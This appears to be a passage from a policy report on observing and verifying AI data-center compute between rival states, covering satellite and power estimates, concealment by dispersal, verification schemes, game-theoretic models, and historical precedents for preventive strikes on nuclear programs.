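The database has grown quickly. It began with 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the database covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. By early December it covered 99 sites but only 46% of the total, presumably because compute elsewhere was growing too.

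About one in five of the power estimates will be off by a factor of more than 1.4. When Epoch AI's analysts compared the cooling model with other evidence, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but they had already used those values to adjust the model, which made the test less demanding. They have also made larger mistakes, once taking the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus for cooling towers and calculating 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much.

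Independent evidence helps analysts estimate how much power a campus uses. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. Even so, a treaty that limited campuses to 1,000 megawatts would be hard to enforce against a campus that outsiders estimated at 1,200, because the true figure could easily be below the limit.

Satellite images are better evidence of construction progress than company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the UAE, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steelwork appeared to be nearing completion only in August. Khazna had promised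 to have the site running by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 for the first phase alone. A government that relied on press releases to predict when a rival's data center would open could be wrong by more than a year.

Once a site is finished, ordinary photographs reveal much less. Cars in the parking lot suggest that people are working inside but don't show what they are doing. Heat is a better sign of activity. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell whether a site is running, and a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take them at a resolution of 3.5 meters.

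| Question | Evidence available to outsiders | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the site? | Images, permits, news | Good, once someone knows roughly where to look |
| How far along is construction? | Repeated images | Good |
| How much power can it use? | Cooling equipment, permits, company and utility statements | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| How much compute does it hold? | Power, plus a judgment about the chips | Fair |
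| Who uses it? | Company statements | Often unknown |
| What is a training run for? | Almost none from outside | Poor |
| Is a breakthrough close? | Almost none from outside | Poor |

Capacity also differs from use, which Epoch AI says typically averages 60% to 80% of capacity at these data centers. Hourly power records might help distinguish training from serving customers, because customer demand rises and falls during the day while a training run can continue through the night. But an owner can do both at once, and no power record would show whether a new model was meant for office software or for weapons. Power records also wouldn't show a discovery that let researchers train the same model with a tenth of the chips.

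### Hiding a large project

Epoch AI thinks a gigawatt campus would be very hard to keep secret and calls the popular comparison between AI and the Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt". The cooling equipment is in plain view, and construction involves thousands of people from many organizations. About 3,000 people were working at Abilene in July 2025.

A more cautious study by the Federation of American Scientists finds that satellite images are poorly suited to discovering data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too much like other industrial sites. Software to find them automatically is still mostly an idea. Amazon's standard data centers are especially plain, with no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

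Both can be right, because confirming what a known site contains is easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI's searches usually begin with an announcement, a news story or a permit, and a secret government project would try to avoid all of these. Its success is therefore mainly evidence that it can find the sites of companies that make little effort to hide them.

If the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in the database are 46% of the world total, the database is missing roughly 18 gigawatts. Given the uncertainty in the coverage estimate, the missing amount could be anywhere from about 4 to 37 gigawatts. Most of it is presumably at ordinary sites that Epoch AI has not yet mapped. But a secret one-gigawatt project would be only about 5% of the 18 gigawatts, so the public data cannot rule one out. Intelligence agencies can probably rule out more because they have better satellites, intercepted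 messages and informers, but they do not publish how much.

A campus that generated all its own power on site would not appear in a utility's forecasts, but its power plant would be large, hot and visible. At xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15, according to the Federation of American Scientists. xAI began removing the extra turbines after complaints, and an image from October showed 12.

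Compute is harder to find when it is dispersed among smaller sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centers below 100 megawatts. If a government divided a one-gigawatt project among 20 sites of 50 megawatts, and a rival had a 70% chance of finding each one, the rival would find 14 on average but would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding all 20. It might also not realize that the sites were being used for the same model. Dispersal would hide the project's size better than its existence, because a rival that had found 14 sites would not know how many more there were.

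### Locating targets and ruling out secrets

Sharing information about a missile force can be dangerous because mobile missiles and submarines survive by hiding, but large data center campuses are already visible. When a research institute publishes a map of them, a great power learns little that helps with targeting, because its own satellites have already photographed the buildings. A militia learns more, though it could get much of the same information from newspapers and free satellite images.

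In the strike condition, a complete map makes an attack more attractive by raising *r*, the share of the danger that a successful strike removes, because the attacker can be sure that no reserve is hidden elsewhere. It makes an attack less attractive if it lowers *q*, the probability of harm. Suppose a government with s = 0.8, D = 100 and C = 10 suspects that its rival has a secret project, and estimates *r* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.5. A strike is worth 12 − 10 = 2. If a complete map then shows that there is no secret project, raising *r* to 0.4 and lowering *q* to 0.3, a strike is worth 9.6 − 10 = −0.4, and the government holds back. If the map had instead revealed an unexpectedly large project, *q* would have risen along with *r*.

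Governments have struggled with this conflict for a long time. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that it is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state could arm secretly while another watches it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the watching state would gain by exploiting what it learned. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, cheating does not pay if

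chance of exposure × value of the agreement ≥ chance of success × gain from success − cost of cheating

The value of the agreement is what the two states together save by keeping it. Suppose this is 10, and a secret program costs 1, has a 10% chance of succeeding in a given period and would bring a gain of 50. The program's expected gain minus its cost is then 4, so the chance of exposure has to be at least 40% to offset it. A program that succeeds exposes itself, which accounts for 10 of those 40 percentage points. The other 30 have to come from the 90% of cases in which the program has not yet succeeded, so monitoring has to catch at least a third of them.

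Satellites could probably detect violations of an agreement that banned new gigawatt campuses. They would be much less likely to detect violations of a ban on a certain kind of training run, because an owner could divide the run among ordinary sites. The monitoring state would then want inspectors inside those sites.

Inspections can also undermine an agreement by revealing information that makes an attack more valuable. Suppose the agreement is worth 55 to the monitoring state and an attack would be worth 45. If its inspectors learned enough to raise the value of an attack to 60, the monitoring state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The other state would foresee this and refuse to let the inspectors in.

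Coe and Vaynman find the same difficulty in three historical cases. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction kept other governments suspicious and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain feared inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not trust limits on Germany without inspections. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the largest warships, which governments could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own.

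By this reasoning, the United States and China would find it easiest to agree on limits that satellites can check, such as a cap on the number of very large campuses or the ban on deep burial considered earlier. But size is a poorer guide to the power of a campus than it was to that of a battleship, because a campus of a given size could serve customers or train a decisive model. The agreement that is easiest to check might therefore not cover what each side fears most.

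Inspections of compute would also threaten security differently from inspections of missiles. Because a campus's location is already known, an inspector might do more harm by copying a training method or a set of weights than by reporting where the campus is. The host would therefore have to worry about losing its technical lead as well as its buildings.

### Attacks without proof

Poor observation can cause a war even when nobody is cheating. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) notes that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make. The threat of preventive war deters these investments when they are perfectly visible, and peace holds. But a state that can hide them may be tempted to build in secret and reveal its new strength only once it is in place. Its rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that it has built anything.

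A simple example shows how such an attack could hit a country that has no secret project. Suppose attacking B does A 10 units of harm, and a successful attack prevents 50 units of harm to A if B has a secret project. If attacks succeed 40% of the time, A gains by attacking when it puts the chance of a secret project above 50%, because 0.4 × 0.5 × 50 = 10. If B hid projects more often than that, A would always attack and B would have no reason to start one, but if B hid them less often, A would never attack and B would want to start one. The equilibrium is therefore at 50%, where half of A's attacks hit B when it has no secret project.

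If attacks succeed 80% of the time, the balance falls to 25%, and three-quarters of the attacks hit an innocent country. More effective weapons discourage most secret projects, but they also make A willing to attack on weaker suspicion.

American companies build their largest campuses in full view, and no rival has attacked them. In Debs and Monteiro's model, visible investments do not lead to war, but only because a credible threat of preventive war deters the dangerous ones. No such threat has stopped construction in the United States. Rivals may think the campuses are not decisive, or may be unwilling to attack a nuclear power. The model's more dangerous case, in which rivals cannot reliably see an investment, better fits the hidden part of AI development, because a laboratory could make a major advance in software without new construction.

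Such models may predict too many wars. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that many of them assume states can foresee shifts in power. Real governments have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and they revise their estimates as they learn more. Models that include this process still produce wars, but fewer.

### Arnold's objection to AI deterrence

MAIM works only if governments can recognize a dangerous project in time to sabotage it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can.

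His main complaint is that supporters of MAIM would watch chips, compute and data centers, which are poor measures of progress toward superintelligence. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on comparable systems, and partly credited better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised, and they could not have foreseen the release from satellite images.

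Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly to detect and respond to. Analysts would have to follow at least a dozen American laboratories and others in Europe and China, some of which split their work across many sites. Spying makes matters worse because an agent close enough to judge a rival's progress is also close enough to steal the work, so each side would try harder to keep the other out and might spread false information to make its own project look less advanced.

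Observers could make two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to build superintelligence. Or the United States might miss a new model design and not act until it was too late. Arnold fears that governments would regard the second mistake as fatal and so accept a high risk of the first. Each government might also attack first because it expects the other to reason this way.

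False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a government watches 100 large sites, one of which houses a dangerous project. A warning sign appears at 90% of dangerous sites and 5% of ordinary ones. On average it would appear at about five ordinary sites, so a site with the sign would have only about a 15% chance of being the dangerous one.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they argue that the danger comes from the race itself, as they do in response to the warning about a hair-trigger balance. They add that chip location checks and AI-assisted inspections could eventually supplement spying.

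But a false alarm is still more dangerous when a government has already prepared an attack. MAIM could reduce the overall danger if talks and inspections came before the threat of attack. Otherwise, governments would have to rely on the kind of evidence Arnold describes.

Arnold does not reject the scheme, but he wants governments to agree on clearer thresholds and to track algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, talent and energy as well as hardware. Companies hold much of that information, so collecting it would require more spying or more cooperation.

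### Reassurance without more exposure

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten verification methods by how much cooperation they require. A country can use satellites, monitor power consumption or encourage whistleblowers with little or no help from its rival. Inspections require the rival's permission, and other methods require rules for advanced chips. The methods that require the least cooperation also reveal the least about what a data center is doing.

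Observation flights would add modestly to what satellites and power data reveal. President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air, but Soviet leaders rejected the idea as espionage. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 later allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another at short notice, with cameras that both sides had inspected. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

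Commercial satellites now take pictures about as detailed as the Open Skies Treaty allowed from aircraft, so flights over computing campuses would reveal few new structures. The main advantage of flights would be shared evidence, since neither government could easily call a picture fake if its own officers had been on the plane. An aircraft with a heat sensor could also check whether a supposedly empty building was in use, though not what any chips inside were computing. Flights would add little risk of attack for campuses that everyone can already see.

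Proposals for checking the computing itself try to do so without revealing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would install devices in each data center that are used only for verification. Computers in a separate center, checked and trusted by both sides, would then examine evidence without disclosing it. The report considers verification less promising for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where detailed checks face severe political obstacles.

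In one version, the owner would keep sealed records of what its chips had done, and the trusted center would repeat a random sample of the work. Inspectors would learn only whether the results matched. If the center checked 1% of the records, and hiding a forbidden training run required 300 false ones, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, these checks would greatly raise the chance of exposing a violation without giving inspectors much they could use in an attack.

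The sample is useful only if the records cover all the chips and nobody has tampered with the devices. Both sides would also have to trust the equipment in the shared center, although each would suspect the other of trying to corrupt it.

Much of the work on verifying AI compute is still at the design stage. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centers while protecting private information. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to identify its errors. By late 2026, outsiders had shown that they could estimate the power of many large sites and follow their construction, but the United States and China had not announced a trial of secret-protecting inspections at any working frontier AI campus.

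Chip location checks would reveal less and might be easier to accept. A server at a known place sends a request to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Using several servers can narrow the area further. The rival could confirm that a chip was in the declared region without learning which building it was in.

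The method depends on protecting the key, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. It also doesn't show what a chip is doing or detect chips that never joined the system. Suppose China declared chips equal to a million H100s, while American estimates of its total supply ranged from 1 million to 1.2 million. Even if every declared chip passed its check, the equivalent of as many as 200,000 H100s could remain unexplained, about twice the computing power of the cluster xAI used to train Grok 4.

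## Whether states would strike: the historical record and war games

A government that cannot account for 200,000 of a rival's chips must still decide whether to act. No state has yet bombed another's computing sites to stop it from building an AI system. Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, but for other reasons. The closest evidence comes from preemptive wars, attacks on nuclear programs, war games, and models.

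### How often fear of attack starts a war

The political scientist Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995). He found three that began mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked very soon: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. He found other motives besides fear in all three.

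Reiter's explanation is partly political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose foreign support it needs. On the morning of October 6, 1973, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, knew that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. She refused to let the air force strike first, largely because Israel would need American help.

Only three of the 67 wars, about 4%, began this way. We can't calculate from this how often governments that fear an attack strike first, because nobody has counted the crises in which they waited. Most of the wars also took place before missiles and nuclear weapons existed. Still, the record is evidence against the idea that exposed forces are enough to start a war. For AI, it suggests that the mutual fear in the earlier game between two projects is a smaller worry than a deliberate preventive attack.

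### Attacks on nuclear programs

The best data on preventive attack come from nuclear programs. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) studies cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states struck another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it.

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy water plant in occupied Norway, and a large bombing raid in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr several times in the 1980s, as part of a campaign against economic and industrial targets. The Gulf strikes on Amazon also came during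 a war that had begun for other reasons.

Attacks in peacetime are much rarer. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two since 1941, both by Israel, against Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor in 2007. The count depends on what qualifies as peace. The United States fired cruise missiles at an Iraqi enrichment plant in January 1993, two years after the Gulf War, but Fuhrmann and Kreps evidently treat that strike as part of a continuing conflict.

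Governments considered many more attacks on nuclear facilities than they made. Fuhrmann's cases include at least eight pairs of countries in which one seriously considered a peacetime strike on the other's facilities but did not carry it out, even though the target had no nuclear arsenal. In India, for example, Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. The true number is probably higher, because some plans will never have leaked.

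States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, the nuclear programs of countries that they had fought before or that had authoritarian governments. Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, for instance, and Fuhrmann attributes this partly to the absence of a major war between the two. Every country without nuclear weapons whose program was attacked was undemocratic, although several democracies also considered building a bomb.

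A Chinese AI project would fit this profile better than an American one in one respect, because China is authoritarian. China and the United States also fought each other in the Korean War.

The evidence about retaliation is harder to interpret. In an earlier version of their study, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) concluded that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers who felt sufficiently threatened. But in Fuhrmann's own case histories, some governments did hold back for these reasons. American officials thought the consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe. Indian officials feared condemnation. In 2007, George W. Bush declined Israel's request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback", even though he thought the mission would be easy.

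Both findings can be true if attackers will accept considerable retaliation but not a catastrophe. Almost all the targets in the data were much weaker than the United States or China is now, so the statistics are weak evidence of what a government would do if the target could destroy its cities.

### Four decisions

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and his administration's options for stopping it included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 he had his envoy in Moscow ask the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, without success. The next year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance in Asia enough to justify an attack. He also doubted that American intelligence had found all the important nuclear plants. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior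 advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked.

China tested its first nuclear bomb in October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but debris from the explosion showed that it used uranium. An attack on the suspected plutonium plant might therefore have started a war without stopping the test.

Israel had an easier target in 1981. Iraq's nuclear program depended on one reactor, and Iraq was too busy fighting Iran to retaliate. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France, which had supplied the reactor, then refused to help the program any further.

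Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) nevertheless finds that the attack had mixed results. Before 1981 Iraq had no organized program to build a bomb, and the reactor was not well suited to making plutonium for one. The attack led Saddam Hussein to start a secret program based on enriching uranium. This route was slower and harder, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. In the strike condition, a successful attack can reduce the danger at first (*r*) but also raise *q* by making the target more hostile and determined.

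North Korea's main nuclear site at Yongbyon was also a concentrated target when the United States considered bombing it in 1994. William Perry, the secretary of defense, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". A war would have endangered Seoul, which lay within range of North Korean artillery. According to Don Oberdorfer's history *The Two Koreas*, American commanders estimated that 90 days of war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties. The United States and North Korea instead reached an agreement that froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years. North Korea secretly pursued enrichment during the freeze and tested its first bomb in 2006.

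Iran is the most recent case and the closest to a hardened campus. It had built its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain. In 2011 and 2012 the Israeli defense minister, Ehud Barak, publicly warned that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" in which Israeli bombs could no longer stop it. Israel let this window of vulnerability close and did not attack until June 2025.

Nine days after Israel's first strikes, American aircraft joined the attack and dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. Burying Fordow had put it beyond Israel's reach, but it had also given the United States, the only country with such bombs, a reason to join in.

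In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought a strike on Iran was less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a war directly. In 2024, the two countries openly attacked each other. By the end of that year, Israel had also badly damaged Iran's air defenses and Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally, so attacking would do Israel less harm than before. The timing is consistent with the strike condition, in which a lower C can matter as much as a nearer danger.

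Estimates of the delay varied widely. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, which leaked within days, put it at a few months. The Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran also suspended cooperation with his inspectors, who could no longer account for about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The attack may have slowed the program, but outsiders knew less afterward about what remained.

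| Case | Ability to retaliate | Decision | Delay | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | Against American forces and allies in Asia | No attack | None | First test in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Very little, during a war with Iran | Israeli attack | A slower technical route | A secret weapons program |
| North Korea, 1994 | Severe, against Seoul | No attack | About eight years for plutonium, by agreement | First test in 2006 |
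| Iran, 2025 | Substantial but weakened | Israeli and American attack | Estimates from a few months to two years | Missiles fired at Israel and a US base, and less access for inspectors |

In these cases, states attacked the countries whose retaliation looked bearable. The longest clear delay came from an agreement, though the threat of attack may have helped bring it about. Four well-known cases can't show how effective bombing is in general, but they give little reason to expect one raid to end a determined program.

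None of the four targets had nuclear weapons at the time. A better comparison for the United States and China may be the Soviet Union's decision in 1969 not to attack Chinese nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border that March, and Soviet leaders seriously considered an attack. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to one. The Soviet Union held back even after the border fighting, and even though China had far weaker forces and had been a nuclear power for less than five years. This is fairly strong evidence that even a small arsenal discourages preventive attack, but it is only one case, and Soviet leaders also had reason to worry about the American reaction.

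### What games can show

War games let researchers study decisions that governments have not yet faced. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, reports a game in which 580 players, working in teams, handled a crisis between nuclear powers. The researchers varied whether a team had a cyberweapon that could disable the enemy's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was similarly vulnerable.

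Teams that knew their system was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although a simple reading of Schelling might suggest they would. They were more inclined to automate their response or let subordinates launch without further orders. The greater danger came from teams that had the cyberweapon and trusted it, because they were more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces.

If governments behaved similarly over compute, an exposed campus would be most dangerous when the rival was confident that its method of attack would work. A government that feared for its own campus would be more likely to adopt automated defenses than to strike first. The result is suggestive, but command systems and data centers are different targets, and the players knew that nobody would die.

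Players in any exercise of this kind can order an attack without suffering its consequences. The designers also choose the scenario, decide which options the players have and judge whether an attack succeeds. If they tell players that a rival will have a decisive AI system on Friday, they remove the uncertainty that might hold back a real president. The tabletop exercises in which Abecassis saw American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotage each other have the same weaknesses. Such games can uncover misunderstandings and options that planners had missed, but the share of teams that attack is not an estimate of the chance of war.

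### A race without bombs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) mathematically models two countries that each choose either a careful "baseline" path to AGI or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same path, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, loss of control or conflict.

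When the rival is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Doing so pays if

(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) > *c*

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The extra chance of winning is then worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table gives one country's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

| Own choice, rival's choice | *c* = 10 | *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, careful | 60 | 60 |
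| Accelerated, careful | 70 | 50 |
| Careful, accelerated | 30 | 10 |
| Accelerated, accelerated | 50 | 30 |

If the shared loss from acceleration is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, even though each would get 60 if both were careful and only 50 if both accelerated. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful will be careful too, but one that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because it suffers the shared loss either way. In this model, a greater danger makes cooperation possible but not certain, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to verify what the other side is doing.

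They also consider a race over many rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that neither country develops AGI, and both then earn something from ordinary progress. If C is what each earns when both are careful, and F is what a country earns by accelerating alone, mutual care is stable when

((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*) × (A − B) − *c*] < C − F

With the figures above and a cost of 10, the expression in square brackets is 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, the payoff per round from care has to be only about 1.1 higher than from accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it has to be 10 higher. Cooperation that seems solid when AGI is distant may therefore fail as AGI gets closer. The model holds *p* constant throughout the race, so this compares two different races and does not follow one race as it speeds up.

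Unlike Root, whose game includes preemptive strikes, Abraham and colleagues do not let either country attack the other. They include great-power conflict only as part of the shared cost, as something that might happen when AGI arrives.

Adding an attack to the RAND model by hand gives a modestly reassuring result. A careful country whose rival accelerates can accelerate too and raise its expected payoff by 20, so it has no need to attack. An attack that subtracted 10 from the attacker's payoff and restored an even chance of winning would appeal only to a country that couldn't accelerate, for example because it lacked chips. This suggests that export controls could make a strike more tempting to the country they hold back. But that country would have to believe that a strike would reduce its payoff by only 10, which is the least plausible assumption between nuclear powers.

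Like the models discussed earlier, this one shows what would follow from certain beliefs. It assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and that AGI definitely arrives. Neither the model nor the war game shows whether officials hold these beliefs, so they add little to the judgment of Burdette and Demelash at RAND that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms.

### The proposal to plan for strikes

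In August 2026, Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* raised the possibility of attacking Chinese data centers directly. Stokes is a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One of the paper's nine recommendations is that the U.S. government hold an exercise to explore in what circumstances and how it might act to keep China from building AGI.

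Stokes thinks that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Of the several forms of intervention he discusses, he lists missiles and bombs last, calling them "the most dangerous" option, with "the most escalation risk" (TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*). At an online event in early September, he said the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should begin working out what intelligence would justify aggressive measures, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*.

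TechRadar recast this as a call to bomb in its headline. It also reported that Stokes regards AGI as inevitable, but CNAS assumes AGI for the sake of argument and takes no position on whether it will arrive. Still, the proposal is more than an academic exercise, because Stokes does want the government to plan for an attack and to consider military action among other measures, including action before China has AGI.

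Stokes also gives reasons against a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. This lowers D in the strike condition. He adds that AGI's arrival may be neither sudden nor observable, which would make it hard for a president to know when to act. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Theft requires the rival's project to be intact, so planners would have to choose between this option and bombing.

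Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, responded with an angry commentary. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and complained that mainstream American media had ignored it. The writer was less worried about Stokes himself than that his ideas might enter official policy, since people from CNAS often go on to work in government. The commentary came closest to a threat when it noted that both countries are nuclear powers and that the meaning of such strikes "needs no elaboration".

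Neither the newspaper commentary nor the CNAS report is a statement of government policy, and neither Beijing nor Washington has made a well-known official statement on the proposal. Public diplomacy was also moving in a different direction, with Trump and Xi agreeing to set up the AI incident channel three weeks after the commentary. But Chinese military planners can read the CNAS report too. If they already suspect the United States of preparing sabotage, a former White House official's request for a plan is unlikely to reassure them.

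A scenario exercise could still be useful if it included the Chinese response. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that such strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers. Officials who had to play out the second and third weeks of an attack might agree.

### Reactors and data centers

How far the nuclear record applies to AI depends partly on how similar the targets are. Both nuclear and AI programs need large, expensive sites and specialized equipment from a few suppliers. Both also have civilian uses, but these have given nuclear sites only limited protection. Osirak, officially a civilian reactor under international safeguards, and Bushehr, which was meant to produce electricity, were both attacked.

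The number of sites matters in both cases. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, while Iran had at least six that an attacker would probably have to destroy. American bombing in 1991 missed parts of Iraq's program because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. An AI project that can continue at several sites should also be harder to stop, whether or not its owner hides them.

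In both cases, finished products also survive an attack if they have already been moved or copied elsewhere. Iran's missing uranium could be moved in a few vehicles, and a model's weights can be copied in far less time than that would take.

Destroying much of a country's compute might delay it by only a few years. Suppose its compute doubles every year and keeps doubling from whatever survives an attack. Destroying half would set the country back one year, destroying three-quarters would set it back two, and destroying 90% would set it back about 3.3. The leading project may be delayed less than the country as a whole. If the project used a quarter of the country's compute and an attack destroyed half of the total, including all of the project's chips, the government could restore the project to its former size by seizing half of the remaining compute from commercial customers. The delay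 would be much longer if the country depended on foreign chips and its suppliers refused to replace them, as France refused to replace Osirak.

Governments also understand the effects of nuclear weapons better than those of AI. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* observes that the harms of information technologies are less tangible and their uses more ambiguous, so leaders feel less urgency about controlling them. Leaders may feel less urgency about bombing them for the same reason. Leaders in 1964 had seen what happened to Hiroshima and still decided against attacking China. Leaders today would have to decide whether to attack over AI based on a forecast, because nobody has seen its military effects.

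The attacker would also have a weaker legal and diplomatic case than governments that attacked nuclear programs. Those governments could at least point to treaties and a widely shared fear of the bomb's spread, whereas no treaty forbids a country from training a powerful model. But data centers also lack the treaty protection that a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations.

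The largest difference is that both leading AI powers already have nuclear weapons, which past attackers were trying to keep their targets from getting. Every peacetime strike in the nuclear record hit a country without them. Openly bombing an American or Chinese campus would therefore have no real precedent, and the decision of 1969 suggests that leaders would be very reluctant to set one. The record is much less reassuring about covert sabotage, which is easier to attempt and to deny, and about campuses in countries without nuclear weapons, such as the UAE.
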